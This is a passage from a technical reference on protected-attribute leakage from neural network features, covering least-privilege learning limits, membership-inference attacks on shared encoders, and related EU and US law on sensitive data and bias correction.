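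One remedy is to reward features from which a decoder can reconstruct the original data, instead of features that predict one label. This improved the results of one method, FARE, on weakly related labels but worsened them on closely related ones, and it gave two other methods only small, inconsistent benefits. When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE directly on each new label, it achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness, so the new labels weren't simply too difficult. The benchmark covers only tabular data and one fairness criterion, and results may differ for medical images.

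### Hiding everything except the target

A stricter goal, called least-privilege learning, is to share features that reveal only the target label. The name comes from a computer security rule that every program should have only the access it needs. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) formally defines this goal and proves that useful features can't fully achieve it in many realistic cases.

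Their definition allows whatever the label itself reveals, which they call fundamental leakage. It then limits what the features add. For every attribute S of the person,

P(correct guess of S from Z and Y) / P(correct guess of S from Y) ≤ 2^γ

where both guesses are the best possible. If γ is 0, the features reveal nothing beyond the label. They measure usefulness in a similar way, as the base-2 logarithm of the accuracy of predicting Y from Z divided by the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The theorem states that this usefulness can't exceed γ. For example, if half of all patients are sick and the features allow 80% accuracy, the ratio is 1.6. Some attribute must then exist that an attacker who already knows the diagnosis can guess at least 1.6 times as accurately with the features as without them.

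The theorem assumes that every label has at least a small probability for every input. This rules out cases where the encoder could compute the label exactly and release only that, so useful features have to describe the image. Suppose half of all X-rays show a certain shadow, and the disease is present in 80% of patients with the shadow and 20% of those without. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess with 80% accuracy whether there is a shadow, but features that record the shadow always reveal it. The proof also assumes a finite number of possible inputs and labels, which is true for digital images.

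The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that sex or race does. The leaked attribute may be artificial. In the proof, it comes close to identifying the individual input, split into arbitrary subcategories. The theorem does not rule out an encoder that hides one named attribute, and if that attribute is unrelated to the disease and its image features, hiding it need not reduce accuracy. However, hiding sex does not ensure that age, smoking or identity is also hidden.

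Stadler and colleagues also conclude that least privilege offers no better trade-off than local differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that any two inputs have similar chances of producing the same features. They prove that differential privacy implies least privilege with the same γ, so the same limit on usefulness applies to both. But that limit may be easier to reach under least privilege, the weaker condition. With one evenly split yes/no input and γ = 1, least privilege allows the encoder to release the input exactly, whereas under differential privacy the released value can be right at most two-thirds of the time.

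Their main experiment used 13,143 face photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "pale skin". They trained networks to predict each of 12 labels, then had an attacker try to infer the other labels from the last layer's features. For every target, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the network's own gain on its target. They then used gradient reversal to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but the attacker's gain on another attribute always exceeded the network's gain on its target, a pattern they compare to whack-a-mole.

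The same pattern appeared in more than five million Texas hospital records. On the Adult dataset, with a different adversarial method, the attacker's gain exceeded the network's for two of the four attributes tested. The attacker's gain is hardest to keep below the network's when the target is difficult to predict, because the network's gain is then small and even slight leakage exceeds it.

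## Misuse of shared features and the law on attribute data

If removal is incomplete or covers only one attribute, the features still contain information that someone else could extract. How easily they could do so depends on what they have besides the features.

### Who could extract the attribute

Suppose a hospital sends a research partner the features of 10,000 chest X-rays, without the images or any record of race. To predict race from the features, the partner must train a probe on labelled examples. If the hospital used a public encoder such as RAD-DINO, the partner can run the same encoder on a research collection that records race, train a probe on the results and apply it to the hospital's features. If the encoder is private, the partner needs either access to it or knowledge of the race of some patients in the file.

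A cloud service that receives features instead of raw data is usually better placed to misuse them. In this arrangement, a phone or hospital computer runs the encoder and sends only the features Z, and the service runs the prediction head. The service often supplied the encoder, so it can compute features for as many labelled images as it can find.

An operator who keeps the attribute head after joint training gets a score for sex or race every time the network runs, and can store that score or use it to sort people. An operator without such a head can train one or repurpose the whole network, as in the overlearning experiments.

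Predictions that a person belongs to a small group are often wrong. Suppose a probe identifies 80% of Black patients but also labels 20% of other patients as Black. Among 1,000 patients, 70 of them Black, it would label 242 as Black, and 186 of those labels would be wrong.

### Harm from inference and harm from decisions

Inferring a protected attribute can harm people even if it changes no decision about them. A caller who chose not to state their ethnicity loses control over who knows it if a model infers it. A probe whose prediction differs from a patient's recorded gender could expose the patient as transgender. A wrong prediction can also end up in someone's file.

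Biased decisions can cause harm without anyone inferring a protected attribute. A disease model that misses more sick women than sick men harms the women it misses, even if nobody predicts their sex from Z. An insurer that predicted race from callers' voices and quoted some of them higher prices would cause harm through both the inference and the biased decision.

A probe measures the risk that someone could infer a protected attribute from the shared features, and error rates in each group measure the harm from decisions. Reducing either one does not necessarily reduce the other.

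### Inferring what the encoder was trained on

Shared features can also reveal information about the training data. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker can tell if a particular task was used to train a shared encoder. In some experiments, each task was one person's data, with a separate head for each person. In others, each task was a prediction problem, such as recognising posts about the programming language Python.

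The attacker can send inputs to the encoder and receive features, but can't see its weights or heads. The test works as follows:

1. Choose at random either a task used in training or a similar one that wasn't.
2. Give the attacker a few examples from that task.
3. The attacker obtains their features and guesses whether the task was used.

Training changes how examples from the same task relate to one another in the features, and the attack uses this change to infer whether a task was used in training. One version rescales the features so that no direction dominates, takes the dot product of each pair of examples, and averages the absolute values. A high average suggests that the task was used. Another version measures how widely the examples spread. Unlike many earlier attacks, neither version requires training a model for comparison.

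The table shows how often the attacker correctly identified people whose data were used, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It uses the spread for faces and the dot products for posts.

| Data | People used in training | Attacker has training examples | Attacker has new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 256 | 61.2% | 2.9% |
| Stack Overflow (posts) | 128 | 98.5% | 8.2% |

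An attacker who holds the actual training examples is a serious threat, but one who has only new photographs of the same person learns little. If one person in 100 had contributed data, 38% of the people the first attacker flagged on CelebA would be contributors, compared with only about 3% for the second attacker.

Abascal and colleagues also analysed a simpler case, in which someone publishes the average of N measurements from each of T people. The attacker multiplies the published average by the average of one person's measurements, after subtracting the true overall mean from both. The expected result is 0 if the person wasn't included. If they were, it is

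(d/T)(v + u/N) with training examples, or (d/T)v with new ones

where d is the number of values in each measurement, v is the variance between people and u the variance within each person's data. With d and T both 256, N = 8 and both variances equal to 1, the results are 1.125 and 1. The theory therefore predicts a slight advantage for an attacker with training examples, whereas on CelebA that attacker detected 21 times as many people. Memorisation is the likely reason. On Stack Overflow, the attack with training examples became much more successful as the gap grew between the model's loss on its training data and its loss on posts by other users.

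When each task was a Stack Overflow topic, the attacker did nearly as well with new examples as with training examples, detecting about 86% of the topics used and wrongly flagging about 14% of the others in both cases.

Abascal and colleagues' attacker already knows which person or topic the examples come from and tries to learn whether the encoder's developers trained it on that task. The answer can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the training set had the same disease. A probe instead predicts the sex or race of the person whose features it receives, even if that person contributed no training data.

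The attack might also help an auditor check whether a developer had trained an encoder with an attribute head. The closest test used 40 facial attributes in CelebA, half of which were used in training. With new photographs and a strict threshold, the attacker flagged 13.5% of the attributes used in training and 6.6% of the others. This evidence is too weak to establish whether any one attribute was used.

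### Safeguards outside the features

Deleting the attribute head before deployment removes the ready-made prediction of sex or race, so staff can't record or use it by accident. But it leaves the encoder unchanged, so anyone with labelled features can train a replacement head, and earlier joint training with a positive gradient scale makes this easier. Deleting the heads also doesn't stop Abascal and colleagues' attack, which uses only the encoder.

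A stronger measure is to keep Z private and release only the disease score. The score can still reveal something about A, especially if the disease is more common in one group, but it is one number, while Z has 1,024. Query limits can slow an attacker who is collecting examples to train a probe, but they can't protect features that the hospital has already sent out as a file.

When a recipient needs the features, the hospital can add a data-use agreement that forbids training attribute probes, linking the features to other records or passing them on. A ban on identifying patients is not enough, because a probe can predict race without identifying anyone. American health privacy rules, for example, require such a ban when hospitals share a "limited data set" for research, but don't require a ban on inferring attributes. An agreement gives the hospital a legal remedy, but the hospital may never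 discover a breach, since the recipient can train a probe on its own computers. The agreement can therefore supplement erasure, which attackers using nonlinear probes can often defeat, but it can't make the features safe by itself.

The main candidate for a defense against Abascal and colleagues' attack is differential privacy applied during training to each person's whole contribution, which limits how much any one person's data can change the encoder. Abascal and colleagues proposed this defense but did not test it. Clipping large gradients, a common part of such methods, did not stop the attack on its own.

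### Inferred attributes under the GDPR

Almost every test and removal method described so far needs records of A. A hospital that has never recorded race can't measure a racial gap in missed diagnoses or fit an eraser for race. If it starts recording race to do either, it creates a sensitive file that someone could misuse.

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a hospital needs no Article 9 exception for a record of a patient's sex alone. But an identifiable patient's X-ray is health data, and so are features that describe it, so the hospital needs an exception to process either, such as explicit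 consent or the provision of medical care.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled that Article 9 can cover data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests online, including their partners' names. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, so the court held that publishing the name was processing of special category data.

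The CJEU's *NADA Austria and Others* (2026) limited what counts as health data. Four athletes had objected to Austrian bodies publishing their doping bans with their names. The court repeated that data count as health data if someone could deduce a person's health from them, but held that a doping ban does not in principle meet that test, and that even naming the banned substance is generally not enough. The publication becomes health data if the substance, combined with other information about the athlete, can reveal something about their health.

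How these rulings apply to neural network features is open to interpretation. On a broad reading, features count as data revealing race whenever a probe can predict race from them, even if the encoder's developers never wanted that information. On a narrower reading, a weak statistical association, like the name of a substance, reveals nothing reliable about an individual. Neither judgment specifies how accurate a deduction must be. *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, an analysis by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the line between ordinary and sensitive data as a key challenge in applying Article 9.

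A paper from the Council of the EU describes the Commission's proposed exception for sensitive data that remain in AI development or operation even though the organisation doesn't aim to process them. The exception could cover an encoder that picks up race by accident, but probably not an attribute head trained to predict race. It is not yet law. Member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

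### The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to infer their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their political, religious or philosophical views, or whether they belong to a trade union. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

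An operator who used an attribute head to sort callers by race would therefore be taking a serious legal risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, gives inferring race from a voice as an example of what the ban covers. The ban's list of attributes does not include sex or age. The Act classes systems that sort people by other protected attributes inferred from biometric data as high-risk, and regulates them rather than banning them.

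The Act exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer could plausibly rely on this exemption to label face photographs by race and check whether a model works equally well for every group.

It is unclear whether the ban covers a disease model that encodes race only as a by-product. Freshfields describes the ban as covering systems designed to determine a listed characteristic, which would exclude such a model, but that reading rests on the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. It is also unclear whether a chest X-ray is biometric data. The AI Act defines biometric data as data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and, unlike the GDPR, doesn't require that the data can identify the person.

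### Permission to use sensitive data for correcting bias

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them, to process special category data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, replaced it with Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of all other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Both groups may process the data only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

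Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, with strong security and pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
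- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Article 4a clearly provides a way to use race records for a bias audit, but it is less clear how much of the work described in this reference it covers. Training a race adversary to correct a measured gap in missed diagnoses fits the article's purpose, while adding a race head only to improve overall accuracy does not. Removing race information from a representation merely because a probe can detect it would be hard to defend as strictly necessary, since encoding alone doesn't establish bias.

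Article 4a's ban on access by other parties could complicate an outside audit, depending on whether an auditor working for the hospital counts as another party. Once the hospital deletes the records, it can't repeat the audit unless it collects them again. The article doesn't mention models trained on the deleted records, such as an attribute head. The permission for the wider group doesn't require organisations to look for bias, so one outside the high-risk rules may lawfully choose not to collect the data.

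### Training and decisions in US law

American law has no single equivalent of Article 4a, and its rules vary by sector. The clearest rule in hiring concerns decisions and comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which since 1991 has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that applied different thresholds to men's and women's model scores to equalise their selection rates would probably break this rule if those scores count as employment test scores.

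The law is less settled on using the attribute only in training. A model trained with gradient reversal applies the same formula to every applicant, and the employer doesn't need to know anyone's race to use it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Court held that an employer could do this only with strong evidence that keeping the results would expose it to liability for the test's unequal effect. But it also wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

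Developers can argue that training a model is like designing a test, while changing its scores after applicants have been ranked is like discarding the results. Critics can argue that using race labels to set a model's weights is itself a decision based on race. *Ricci* doesn't resolve this, because it concerned a written exam whose results the city already had. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) didn't concern machine learning either, but it struck down race-conscious university admissions and may make courts more sceptical of training with race labels.

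Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions that include monitoring home loans. Outside those exceptions, a lender may have to estimate race from names and addresses to test a model for racial bias. Errors in those estimates can distort the racial gap the lender measures.
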